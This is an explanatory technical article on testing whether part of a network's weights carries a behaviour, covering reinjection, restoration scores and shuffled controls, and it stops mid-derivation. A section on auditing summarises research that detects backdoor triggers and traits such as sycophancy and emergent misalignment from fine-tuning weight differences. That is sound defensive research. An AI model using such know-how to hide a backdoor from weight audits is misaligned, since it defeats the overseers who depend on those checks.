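# Testing whether a part of a network's weights carries a specific behaviour

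## What does it mean for weights to hold a behaviour?

Localisation means trying to find the part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour, such as solving arithmetic problems, refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user. It is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Some researchers look for the behaviour in the signals that pass through a network while it runs. Others look in the weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts, and conclude that a layer, a matrix or a smaller part of the weights holds the behaviour.

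A large model has billions of weights, and almost any big change to them alters what the model does, so a claim that particular weights carry a behaviour needs a test. In one simple test, an experimenter removes the suspected weights so that the behaviour weakens or disappears, then puts one part of them back and measures how much of the behaviour returns. The experimenter then repeats this with the values in that part randomly shuffled. The part counts as carrying the behaviour only if the original restores more of it than the shuffled copy does.

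### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes from an input, differ from one input to the next. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies a list of activations x by a matrix of weights W and passes on the product Wx. Editing W changes the response to every later input, whereas overwriting x affects a single run.

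Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer computes

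z′ = z + Attention(z), and then z″ = z′ + MLP(z′).

Both parts read the vector, compute something and add the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds to it persists unless a later layer removes it. A signal that is easy to see in the stream at layer 20 may therefore come from weights in layer 3.

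The weight residual, R = W − W₀, is what remains after subtracting a simplified or earlier version of the weights, W₀, from the full weights, W. It is the same for every input, unlike the residual stream, which consists of activations that change with the input.

### Where a weight residual comes from

The question of whether part of a network's weights holds a behaviour can arise from compression. Developers shrink models by storing an approximation of the weights, which leaves an error. *Neural Weight Compression for Language Models* (2025) defines this error for each column as the original minus the compressed version, and adjusts the columns not yet compressed to compensate. Engineers want to cancel the error, but if compression damages one ability and spares the rest, it is reasonable to ask whether the discarded part held that ability.

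Truncation is a special case in which the weight residual consists of the smaller components of the matrix's singular value decomposition. This decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of components, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength, called its singular value. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a component with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), whose singular value is 4, and a component with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose singular value is 2. Keeping only the larger component leaves the smaller one as the weight residual.

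The usual measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here it is √20, or about 4.5, for the full matrix and 2 for the residual. For the input (1, 1), the truncated matrix gives the same output as the full matrix, (4, 4). For the input (1, −1), the full matrix gives (2, −2) but the truncated one gives (0, 0), because the response to that input came entirely from the smaller component, which truncation removed. A residual that is small by this measure can therefore matter a great deal to one behaviour and not at all to another.

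Most of the literature studies the weight residual from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. This residual, the fine-tuning difference, is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. The same subtraction works between two points in a single training run. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) moved weights from a mature 410-million-parameter model into an earlier version of the same model that did badly at choosing between names. Moving the weights of one attention head, one of the units that work in parallel inside the attention part, closed 67.9 percent of the gap between the two versions. Adding eight more heads or other components that favour the correct name raised this to 88.1 percent.

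A large residual may contain little that anyone can find. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) reports that the best linear mapping from a larger model's weights to a smaller model's explained only about 30 percent of the variance in the smaller model's weights. Predictors trained to guess the residual in some layers did no better on other layers than guessing zero, or than predictors trained on a shuffled residual. This search covered only patterns that layers share and did not test behaviour, so the residual may still be essential to what the smaller model does.

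### Four claims in one sentence

Testing a claim about behaviour requires two models to compare and a behaviour score, such as accuracy on a task or the share of answers that show some trait. The intact model has its full weights, and the stripped model is the same model without the weight residual. A piece is a defined part of that residual, such as one layer's share, one matrix or one singular component. Reinjection adds only one piece back to the stripped model. Restoration is the share of the gap in behaviour score between the stripped and intact models that reinjection closes.

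With these terms in place, the sentence "the behaviour is in these weights" turns out to have at least four meanings:

- Putting the weights back restores the behaviour.
- Removing the weights destroys the behaviour.
- The weights store the behaviour, and do not merely pass on a signal that other weights produce.
- Changing the weights changes this behaviour and no other.

Restoring a behaviour and destroying it test different properties of a piece of the weights. Suppose a behaviour appears whenever some internal signal reaches a strength of 1. If two pieces each supply a strength of 1, either one restores the behaviour alone, and removing just one leaves the behaviour intact. If each supplies one half, removing either destroys the behaviour, but putting back only one does not restore it.

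Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, fine-tuned CLIP, a network that matches images to text, to recognise 13 patterns in financial charts, which raised its accuracy from 0.136 to 0.985. When they kept only the changes to the attention matrices that determine what content attention moves, and undid the rest, accuracy was 0.822, which preserved about 81 percent of the gain. They then performed an ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of a model to see what is lost. They undid those same changes and kept all the others, and accuracy stayed at 0.985. On photographs of aircraft, keeping only the corresponding changes preserved just 43 percent of the gain, but undoing them lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points.

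Accuracy also did not capture the full effect. Removal reduced the margin by which the correct class beat its closest rival in all five settings, including the charts, where accuracy did not fall. Whether a piece counts as needed therefore depends on the behaviour score as well as on the piece.

Activation patching, the most common method of localisation, does not settle which weights store a behaviour. It replaces some of a model's internal activations with those from another run to see which ones change the output. Suppose weights in an early layer detect an instruction and an attention head ten layers later gathers the result. Patching the head's activations would change the output even if the head's own weights had nothing to do with recognising instructions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Weight Patching*, so they move weights between models rather than patching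 activations.

The claim that a change affects only one behaviour is the hardest of the four to support, because it requires measuring other behaviours too, and these often change as well. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a model that had become harmful on unrelated subjects after narrow training in bad advice. The intervention on activations that prevented this wider harm also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach.

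### Who relies on such claims

Finding behaviours in weights is useful for audits, because an auditor often has a model's weights but not its training data, and cannot test for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) extracted the 20 largest singular components of the fine-tuning difference for each of two matrices per layer, then monitored for inputs that produced unusual activity along those directions. On models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches off safety training, this method flagged 93 to 100 percent of triggered answers, with false alarms below 1 percent. On models trained to forget a subject, it detected 36 to 95 percent of questions about that subject.

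Flagging an input shows that a direction is active when the behaviour occurs, but not whether adding the component alone would bring the behaviour back. A strong signal in the weight difference may also be unrelated to the behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks tokens by how strongly the weight difference acts on them, and reports that the raw scores of two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes correlate at 0.78. Much of the ranking reflects the base model they share, and the method has to correct for this before it can recover a trigger. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* instead takes two fine-tunes, one that induces a trait such as sycophancy and one that induces its opposite, and subtracts one weight difference from the other. Its preliminary evidence suggests that the resulting direction can help detect worrying traits during training.

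Removing a trait requires more than auditing for it, because the deletion must destroy the trait and should spare everything else. One approach is to choose in advance which weights will hold the trait. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia so that articles on biology mainly updated a reserved set of weights, then set those weights to zero. Biology knowledge dropped and other knowledge mostly survived, although training on general knowledge became 6 percent less efficient. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) applies a similar idea with small added modules that an operator can switch on or off for different users.

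Both methods shape the model from the start of training. As *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) points out, they do not apply to a finished model whose knowledge is already spread across its parameters. In that case, researchers first have to find the relevant weights. If they get the location wrong, either the trait survives or something else breaks.

Model merging, which combines the weights of several specialised models into one, also requires the weights to still work after they are moved into a new model. Sun and colleagues used their scores for individual components to decide how much of each specialised model to keep, and report the best overall average among the combinations they tested.

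### What researchers call a carrier

The word "carrier" is used throughout this literature with varying meanings. Sun and colleagues use it for a candidate attention head or single MLP neuron whose specialised weights, when transplanted into the base model, help to recover an internal state associated with following instructions. They score this recovery from the model's activations, not directly from its answers.

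In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) train a model so that its fine-tuning changes survive only in a sparse subnetwork, which is sufficient for the behaviour and "by construction, necessary for it". The model's weights are W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW, where ΔW is the fine-tuning difference and M is a grid of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each entry. Setting M to all zeros restores the base model exactly. Necessity here applies to the subnetwork as a whole and doesn't imply that every part of it matters. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract uses the stronger-sounding phrase "mechanistically necessary".

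Other researchers locate the carrier in the network's activations rather than its weights. For Nadaf, it is a subspace, a small set of directions, in the residual stream at particular layers. This subspace was present before the harmful fine-tuning began, and editing the weights after training did not remove the harmful disposition. The "causal carriers" in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) are also subspaces of activations, found by training. In one experiment, training a subspace for control as well as for transplanting made it 7.9 points better at control and 1.9 points worse at transplanting, so the best subspace differed slightly between the two purposes.

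*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) defines a carrier as a direction in the residual stream together with a number that sets how strongly the model writes along it for a given input. One source of confusion is that we can infer little about the effect of ablating a carrier from the effect of patching it, or the reverse. If the number is 5 for both of two inputs, patching the carrier from one input to the other changes nothing, because patching measures the difference between them, but ablating it removes all 5 units.

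From here on, a carrier candidate is a piece of the weight residual that somebody proposes as holding a behaviour. It is a set of weights, not a direction in the residual stream. The first test it must pass is a comparison with its shuffled control, a copy of the piece with its entries, rows or columns in random order. A piece "carries" a behaviour only in the sense that adding it to the stripped model restores more of the behaviour than adding the shuffled control in the same way. Claims about necessity, storage or selectivity each need separate evidence.

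## How does the reinjection test work?

The reinjection test compares how much of the behaviour a carrier candidate restores with how much its shuffled copies restore. If the copies restore about as much, the candidate fails, no matter how much it restores.

No published paper appears to state this rule for weights, so the case for it rests on its logic. Several papers use parts of the test, and one experiment on a pruned image classifier is close to the full test.

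### The procedure

Let B be the weights of the stripped model and R the weight residual, so that the intact model has the weights W = B + R. The residual is a sum of pieces:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

The experimenter decides how to divide it. Dividing by layer gives a few dozen pieces in a typical language model, while dividing every matrix into singular components gives many thousands. Each piece is zero outside the matrices it covers, so adding one to B always produces a complete model that can run.

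If m is the behaviour score, the restoration of a piece r is

restoration(r) = [m(B + r) − m(B)] / [m(W) − m(B)].

Restoration is 0 if adding the piece back does not change the score, and 1 if the piece alone restores the intact model's score. It is negative if the piece makes the stripped model worse, and it can exceed 1 if the pieces still missing would have suppressed the behaviour.

The test has six steps:

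1. Choose a behaviour score and set aside test prompts.
2. Score the intact and stripped models on those prompts, and stop if the two barely differ.
3. Choose a piece, using other prompts or the weights alone.
4. Add the piece to the stripped model and compute its restoration.
5. Shuffle the piece, add the shuffled copy to the original stripped model and compute its restoration in the same way. Repeat this with many new random orders.
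6. Compare the restoration of the piece with those of its copies.

Experimenters can shuffle the piece's numbers in several ways, but every shuffled copy has the same Frobenius norm as the piece because it contains the same numbers. Any difference in how well the piece and a copy restore the behaviour therefore cannot come from the overall size of the change.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a good candidate for this test. It examined how reinforcement learning (training by reward) changed 280 weight matrices in a chess-playing model. The largest change was in an MLP matrix in layer 19, and a single singular component accounted for 89.2 percent of that change's squared size. The paper proposes adding components like this one to the model from before reinforcement learning, to see whether part of the gain in legal moves returns. That would be step 4, but a partial return would be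 hard to interpret without step 5, which would show what a random change of the same size does to the same matrix.

Step 5 calls for many copies because a single random draw may be unusually helpful or harmful. Nadaf compared removing a subspace of activations with removing a random one, but drew the random subspace only once. Repeating the comparison on three training runs showed how much the result varied between runs, but not how much it would have varied between random subspaces.

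### A worked example

Suppose the intact model scores 80 and the stripped model scores 30, a gap of 50 points. An experimenter tests two pieces, A and B (here B is a piece, not the stripped weights), and makes many shuffled copies of each.

| | Score with the piece | Restoration | Average score with shuffled copies | Average restoration of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece A | 55 | 0.50 | 32 | 0.04 |
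| Piece B | 52 | 0.44 | 50 | 0.40 |

Piece A passes because shuffling its numbers removes almost all of its effect. Piece B's shuffled copies restore nearly as much of the behaviour as B itself. If individual copies score anywhere from 46 to 54, B's score of 52 is ordinary for a random arrangement of its numbers, so B fails. Without the last two columns, the pieces would look much alike, and readers would naturally conclude that each holds nearly half of the behaviour.

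Random numbers can raise a stripped model's score without restoring its ability to answer the questions. Suppose the test consists of yes-or-no questions and "yes" is the right answer to 30 percent of them. A stripped model that always answers "yes" scores 30 percent. Any disturbance that makes it answer at random raises its score to about 50 percent.

Shang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *QuantForge*, apply the same reasoning to compression. In their hypothetical case, keeping the largest 1 percent of a model's weights at higher precision improves its score. This could be because those particular weights are important, or because the model has extra storage. The test is to give the same storage to a random 1 percent of the weights instead. If that also improves the score, the extra storage could explain the gain, whereas if only the largest weights help, it matters which weights are chosen.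 Shang and colleagues also point out that a method can remain useful after its explanation has failed. An engineer who only wants a higher score might keep piece B, but should not describe it as where the behaviour is located.

The example also shows that the piece's effect should be compared with that of a random piece. Nadaf argues that removing any set of directions from the residual stream destroys some information, so the null hypothesis (the assumption that a test tries to overturn) should be that the chosen set has the same effect as a random one, not that it has no effect. Nadaf therefore divided the effect of the random subspace by the effect of the chosen one. This ratio should be near 1 if the chosen subspace matters no more than a random one and near 0 if it matters much more, and it was 0.007. The same calculation for reinjection gives 0.04/0.50 = 0.08 for piece A and 0.40/0.44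 = 0.91 for piece B.

### What "only if" means

The words "only if" mean that a piece must beat its shuffled copies for the claim to hold, but beating them does not prove everything that people may mean by the claim. Piece A's success shows that the arrangement of its numbers affects the score. It does not show whether the piece is needed, stores the behaviour or affects only this behaviour.

A piece can also fail the test even though the behaviour needs it. In the previous section's example, two pieces each supply half of a signal the behaviour needs, so each has a restoration of 0 and fails. If each piece supplied the full signal, each would have a restoration of 1, and the restorations would add up to 2. Adding individual restorations therefore doesn't reliably give the joint restoration, so the values for A and B in the worked example, 0.50 and 0.44, do not imply that the two pieces together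 would restore 94 percent of the gap.

A piece can also score higher than its shuffled copies without restoring anything. Suppose the stripped model scores 30 with or without piece C, while C's shuffled copies damage the model and average 20. C scores 10 points above its control, but its restoration is 0. To pass, a piece must therefore raise the stripped model's score, and by more than its copies do. Reporting the copies' scores next to the stripped model's score, and not just the difference between piece and copies, helps a reader tell a helpful piece from a harmful control.

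In at least some settings, random changes neither help nor hurt much. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) took weight changes that let one image classifier explain its predictions and added them to other classifiers. As a control, it added random numbers with the same overall size, which had no distinguishable effect on any measure, even though they were 2.4 to 3.0 times as large as the changes that fine-tuning had made to the receiving classifiers. Results like piece A's are therefore realistic. The experiment does not show that results like piece B's are rare, because it used working classifiers, and a model damaged by stripping may react quite differently to a random change.

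### What has to be in place first

The first precondition is that the intact model scores clearly higher than the stripped model. Suppose they score 80 and 78, and chance moves any score by about a point. Reinjecting a useless piece could easily give a score of 79, which is a restoration of 0.50, the same as piece A's. A small gap does not change whether a piece scores higher than its copies, because the denominator is the same for all of them. But it makes restoration almost meaningless as a measure of how much came back, and with no gap there is nothing to restore.

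A large gap is not enough if the intact model never showed the behaviour reliably. *SCIT* (2026), which looks for carriers in a model's activations, first requires the model to be competent at the task. If the model fails this check, the paper treats the failure as a limit of the model's competence and makes no claim about where the carrier is.

The second precondition is that the experimenter chooses the behaviour score before running the test. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and a grader's ratings can all give different restorations, so an experimenter who tries several can report only the one that gives the highest restoration. Shang and colleagues guard against a similar problem by recording what each explanation predicts before they run the comparison. The choice of score also affects how easily random changes can appear to restore the behaviour. In the yes-or-no example,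 averaging the accuracy on "yes" questions with the accuracy on "no" questions gives 50 both to a model that always answers "yes" and to one that answers at random, so the apparent restoration by piece B's copies disappears.

The third precondition is that the experimenter did not use the test prompts to choose the piece. Suppose an experimenter tries 200 useless pieces on the same prompts, and chance moves each score by about 2 points. The highest-scoring piece will typically score 5 or 6 points above the stripped model. The shuffled control does not detect this error, because the experimenter chose the piece for its lucky score and then made the shuffled copies without selecting among them. The copies average no gain, so the useless piece passes. Its advantage would usually vanish on new prompts.

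An experimenter who chooses a piece from the weights alone, as one could with the chess model, avoids this problem. If an algorithm searches for the piece by measuring behaviour, the experimenter has to use one set of prompts for the search and another for the test, and score the shuffled copies on the second set as well.

### How much of the test already exists

The reinjection step goes back at least to *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), which introduced model grafting. A graft sets a chosen group of weights to their fine-tuned values and leaves the rest as they were before fine-tuning. The result has the same form as the masked model of Lin and colleagues, W_base + M ⊙ ΔW, which is the stripped model plus one piece of the fine-tuning difference. The paper defines a good graft as one that involves very few weights and performs about as well as the fine-tuned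 model.

Grafts can be extremely small. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) cites earlier work in which grafting about 0.01 percent of the parameters onto the original model recovered more than 95 percent of fine-tuned performance. The two criteria for a graft are small size and good performance. Although random changes to so few weights would probably do very little, meeting these criteria cannot establish how much of the recovery depends on the exact values, because they do not include a comparison with a shuffled copy.

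*Transferring Visual Explainability* uses a formula similar to the restoration formula. It calculates a control's "recovery" by dividing the control's improvement over adding nothing by the improvement from the real weight change. The main difference is that the denominator comes from the change under study rather than from an intact model, so the real change always scores exactly 1.

Other papers have tried random substitutes for a weight change. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) moved fine-tuning differences from one image model to another, keeping only the entries that passed a rule based on the receiving model's gradients. It then replaced the fine-tuning difference with random numbers of the same mean and spread and applied the same rule. The random version averaged about 55 on five datasets, against 94.7 for a fully fine-tuned model,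 and was often little or no better than leaving the receiving model unchanged. The filtering therefore could not explain the success of the real fine-tuning difference.

These controls use newly generated numbers. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to a shuffled control by rearranging the entries of a training update and flipping some of their signs at random, which leaves the update's size unchanged. The paper limits its claims from this comparison, which used three random draws on one training run, was scored only on the training split, and let values move between different parts of the network. A separate control on held-out images kept values within their layers.

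*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) has already compared a real restoration with shuffled ones in activations. It altered a model's activations at layer 12, then restored the later activations to their normal values to measure how much of the effect this cancelled. As controls, it repeated the restoration twice with the entries in random order and with random signs. The real restoration differed from the average of the two controls by 6.87 logits (interval 6.28 to 7.39). A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible answer before converting scores to probabilities.

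*SCIT* uses a similar explicit decision rule. It studies models that reason through internal vectors rather than written steps, and it swaps segments of their cache, which stores activations from earlier positions. A segment counts as a carrier only when swapping it makes the expected answer the most likely candidate at least 80 percent of the time, while swapping its main competitor does so at most 25 percent of the time, which is roughly chance with four possible answers. For the main results, the model's actual output must also agree. The paper describes its thresholds as reporting conventions, and changing them did not alter the verdicts in its largest experiments. The control is another segment rather than a shuffled copy, so the rule establishes that one location works better than another.

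### Restoring classes in a pruned vision transformer

The most complete test of this kind on weights is in Zhang (2026), *Sparse but Not Simpler*, which used DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang pruned the model by setting some of its weights to zero. One version removed the smallest 70 percent of weights. Another used Wanda, a method that selects weights by both their size and the strength of the signal they usually receive. Developers normally retrain a pruned model to recover its accuracy, but Zhang skipped this step so that all the damage would come from the missing weights. The original model is the intact model, the pruned one is the stripped model, and the removed weights form the weight residual.

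To choose the pieces, Zhang first found a "class circuit" for each of 100 classes in the intact model. A circuit is a small set of nodes, such as attention heads and MLP units, that can reproduce the model's decision on whether an image shows a given class while all other nodes are held at their average values. The circuit for American alligators contained 16.7 percent of the model's 74,160 nodes. Each class's piece consisted of removed weights that connected two nodes in its circuit. Zhang used training images to find the circuits and separate validation images to measure the damage, so the experiment met the third precondition.

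Zhang ran a separate restoration for each class. In the Wanda version, each restoration returned an average of 3.6 percent of the weights in the transformer's linear layers, or about 3 million. The main behaviour score was the log probability the model gave the correct class, averaged over 50 images. Restoring a class's own circuit reversed 93 percent of the total drop in this score after Wanda pruning (95 percent interval 86 to 101) and 81 percent after pruning by size (76 to 87). In the Wanda version, average accuracy rose from 70 to 84 percent. The 84 percent is an average over 100 separate repairs, not the accuracy of one repaired model.

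Zhang compared these results with several other ways of spending a similar budget of restored weights:

| Weights put back | Share of damage reversed |
|---|---|
| The class's own circuit | 93% (Wanda), 81% (by size) |
| Circuits of three other classes | At most 42% |
| Connections between randomly chosen nodes | At most 22% |
| Weights outside the circuit, with equal numbers per layer and importance range | 8% (Wanda), 6% (by size) |
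| Best selection by class-specific importance | 65% (Wanda), 66% (by size) |

Random nodes were restored to check whether putting back about 3 million weights anywhere would help. It helped a little, so comparing the circuit only with doing nothing would have exaggerated the circuit's role. Restoring other classes' circuits helped more than restoring random nodes, probably because some of the recovery comes from nodes that several classes' circuits share. For the alligator class, restoring its own circuit reversed 79 percent of the damage, while restoring the other circuits reversed 28 percent.

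The matched weights outside the circuit controlled for another possibility, that a circuit might do well just because its weights lie in influential layers or because the pruning method had ranked them as relatively important. Zhang first drew control weights from the same layers with similar pruning scores, but some layers had too few such weights to match the circuit. In a stricter version, both sides restored the same number of weights from every layer and every tenth of the score range. The circuit still reversed more of the damage in all 100 classes under both pruning methods. In the Wanda version, it reversed 94 percent, compared with 8 percent for the control weights. However, this control was at a disadvantage because it could use only weights outside the circuit, whereas random nodes sometimes fell inside it.

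The strongest alternative to restoring the circuit was restoring weights chosen by their estimated importance to the class. The best such selection reversed about two thirds of the damage. After pruning by size, the circuit beat the strongest importance measure in only 73 of the 100 classes. A class's circuit is therefore a very good choice of weights to restore, but other choices also work.

The behaviour score needs care. Pruning cut accuracy on alligators from 92 to 48 percent, and restoring the alligator circuit brought it back to 92. Restoration was therefore complete by accuracy but 0.79 by log-probability. Zhang also chose weights using a formula that predicted which would most improve the class's score in the pruned model. The resulting models assigned the class to nearly everything, raising its share of predictions on other images by 60 to 88 percentage points. Zhang did not count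 these as repairs, because the rules allowed a rise of at most one point.

A smaller experiment on a related model, DeiT-B, gave similar results in 20 classes. After Wanda pruning, reinjecting the class's own circuit reversed 80 percent of the damage, while reinjecting other classes' circuits reversed at most 37 percent.

All of Zhang's controls restored different weights at their correct original values. A shuffled control would restore the same weights but shuffle their values among them. Without it, the experiment shows that these connections matter more than others, but doesn't show that their exact strengths matter. If a shuffled alligator circuit also reversed most of the damage, the circuit would fail the reinjection test despite beating every control in the table. Older evidence makes that seem unlikely. When *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) shuffled the weights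 of partly trained image networks within each layer, the networks did no better than with their initial random weights. But that experiment shuffled every weight in the network, while a shuffled circuit would leave the surviving 30 percent in place.

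## What should the shuffled control keep the same?

A shuffled copy has the same Frobenius norm as the original piece, but it may differ in other ways, such as which inputs it responds to, where it writes in the residual stream, and its rank (the number of nonzero singular values). If the copy shares a property with the piece but restores less of the behaviour, that property alone cannot explain why the piece restores more. Each type of control therefore tests a different explanation, and a piece can do better than one control and worse than another.

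### The main controls

| Control | Keeps | Destroys | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling all entries | The numbers, the Frobenius norm | Rank, singular values, all directions | Any change made of these numbers would work |
| Permuting columns | The numbers, singular values, output directions | Which inputs the piece responds to | Any signal in these output directions would work |
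| Permuting rows | The numbers, singular values, input directions | Where the piece writes | Any response to these inputs would work |
| Random rotation of one side | Singular values, directions on the other side | The individual numbers, directions on the rotated side | The same as for a permutation of that side |
| Swapping pieces between layers | Everything inside the piece | Its place in the network | Any trained piece would work |
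| Gaussian noise of equal size | The Frobenius norm | Everything else | Any disturbance of this size would work |
| Random subspace of equal rank | Rank | All directions | Any change of this rank would work |

Permuting columns and permuting rows have different effects because, in the product Wx, each column of W holds the weights on one input and each row produces one output. Suppose a piece detects medical questions and adds a signal that makes the model recommend caution. Permuting its columns keeps the signal but makes unrelated inputs trigger it, while permuting its rows keeps the detector but sends its output to the wrong places. If the column-permuted copies restore as much caution as the piece does, adding more of that signal may be enough to produce the effect, whatever triggers it.

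Gaussian noise is the crudest control. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) draws each entry from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the original matrix's entries. For a matrix with a million entries that average zero, the noise typically matches the original norm to within about 0.1 percent. Unlike an entry shuffle, the noise contains no unusually large numbers, so it cannot test whether a few extreme weights would have the same effect anywhere in the matrix.

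Swapping pieces between layers is the only control in the table that uses other trained weights. Because all layers read from and write to the same residual stream, a piece from layer 12 may still work in layer 13. That result would be evidence against the behaviour belonging to layer 12, but not against the piece's contents mattering. The two matrices must have the same shape, and the experimenter may need to rescale the swapped piece to match the norm of the one it replaces.

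### Singular values and rank

To prove that permuting columns keeps the singular values, write the reordering as multiplication by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The permuted piece is rP. Reordering and then undoing the reordering changes nothing, so PPᵀ = I, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Therefore

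(rP)(rP)ᵀ = rPPᵀrᵀ = rrᵀ.

The matrices r and rP have the same singular values, because these are the square roots of the eigenvalues of rrᵀ, and (rP)(rP)ᵀ = rrᵀ when PPᵀ = I. They also have the same Frobenius norm, because its square is the sum of the squared singular values. Kumar and Najan (2026) give this proof for the final layer of a network in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* The proof also covers random rotations, which satisfy PPᵀ = I too, and a similar argument covers rows.

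Shuffling all of a matrix's entries usually changes its singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank one because the second row is twice the first, and its singular values are 5 and 0. Swapping the two numbers in the second row gives the rows (1, 2) and (4, 2), which are not multiples of each other, so the rank is now two. The norm is still 5, but the singular values are about 4.84 and 1.24. Two thirds of all arrangements of these four numbers have rank two.

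Almost every arrangement of a large matrix's entries has full rank. *Circular law for random matrices with exchangeable entries* (2014) bounds the smallest singular value of a fixed matrix after a random shuffle of its entries. *The smallest singular value of random combinatorial matrices* (2020) gives a version of this bound for an n by n matrix whose entries sum to zero and have squares that sum to n². The chance that the smallest singular value is zero, which would mean the shuffled matrix lacks full rank, is then at most a constant times 1/√n. The main exception is a piece that is mostly zeros. If only 50 of its entries are nonzero, no shuffle can raise its rank above 50.

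An entry shuffle also makes the singular values more equal. Unless a few entries dominate, the largest singular value of a shuffled d by d piece with Frobenius norm s is near 2s/√d, by random matrix theory. For d = 1,000, this is about 6 percent of s, whereas a rank-one piece has a single nonzero singular value, equal to s. Real fine-tuning differences are closer to the rank-one case than to noise. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) found them far more concentrated in their largest singular components than noise is. It also cites earlier work in which the singular values of a fully fine-tuned matrix resembled those of the original matrix plus Gaussian noise. To see this concentration, the experimenter has to compare the fine-tuning difference with noise, rather than the full fine-tuned matrix with the original plus noise.

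Statisticians use this effect of shuffling to decide how many components of a dataset are real. Parallel analysis (Horn, 1965) shuffles the numbers within each column separately and keeps a component only if its singular value is larger than the corresponding one in the shuffled data. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) showed that, under certain conditions, the method reliably finds large components but misses smaller ones. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) explains that shuffling breaks up a strong component but leaves its numbers in the data, where they add noise.

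The same problem arises if an experimenter tests a small piece of the weight residual against a shuffle of the whole residual. In the chess model described earlier, one component accounted for 89.2 percent of a change's squared size. A shuffle of the whole change would be about three times as large as all the other components combined, so it would not be a fair control for any of them. The experimenter should shuffle only the piece under test.

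### Why permuting hidden units is not a control

Some rearrangements change the weights without changing what the network computes. Take an MLP that computes W₂φ(W₁x), where φ acts on each hidden unit separately. Reorder the rows of W₁ with P and the columns of W₂ to match. The output is

W₂Pᵀφ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPφ(W₁x) = W₂φ(W₁x).

The middle step works because reordering the units before or after applying φ gives the same result. Each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, and only its position in the list changes. Many language models have three matrices in each MLP, two leading into the hidden units and one leading out. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* applies the same reordering to all three, again without changing the output.

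A shuffled copy that gives the same outputs as the original can't be used to test whether the arrangement of the weights matters. For example, reordering the hidden units of a complete model after reinjection leaves its outputs unchanged, so every control would score exactly the same as the piece, and every piece would fail the test.

This holds only if the stripped weights are permuted in the same way as the piece. With the piece in place, the MLP computes (B₂ + r₂)φ((B₁ + r₁)x). Applying the same permutation to the hidden units of r₁ and r₂, while leaving B₁ and B₂ alone, usually changes the output, because the piece's weights then lead into and out of different units of the stripped model. This is a valid control for testing whether the piece has to line up with the stripped model's existing units, or whether r₁ and r₂ work together at any units.

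Even a one-sided permutation can have no effect, for example if it swaps two units that are never active. When Kumar and Najan permuted columns in the final layer of 60 small image classifiers, 8 of them gave the same answers as before on all 10,000 test images. An experimenter should confirm that each shuffled copy changes the model's outputs before treating it as a control.

Copies with similar overall accuracy can also differ in their individual answers. In the same classifiers, the accuracy after one column permutation correlated at 0.975 with the accuracy after a random exchange of two columns. But in the typical network, a random exchange reproduced only 13.8 percent of the individual answers that the first permutation had changed. A reinjection test is therefore more informative if it compares which answers the piece and its copies restore, as well as how many.

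### How easy each control is to beat

A simple case shows how much the choice of control matters. Suppose a piece of a d by d matrix has rank one and size s:

r = s·uvᵀ.

The piece r is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is s·uᵢ·vⱼ, where u and v are each a list of d numbers whose squares sum to 1. It responds to inputs along v, and its output lies along u. Reading it along its own directions means feeding it v and measuring the output along u, which gives uᵀrv = s.

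Now shuffle all the entries. Assume that the numbers in u and in v each average zero and that no few of them dominate. The squared entries of r sum to s² and there are d² of them, so a typical entry has size s/d. The reading uᵀr′v of the shuffled copy r′ multiplies each entry by a weight uᵢvⱼ of typical size 1/d. It is a sum of d² terms of size s/d², and after the shuffle their signs are essentially random. A sum of N terms with random signs grows as √N, so the typical reading is

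d × s/d² = s/d.

The exact standard deviation is s/√(d² − 1).

A column permutation reorders v but leaves u unchanged, so the reading is s·vᵀPv. Here vᵀPv is a sum of d products with random signs and typical size 1/d, so its typical size is about √d × 1/d = 1/√d. The typical size of the reading is therefore about s/√d, and its exact standard deviation is s/√(d − 1).

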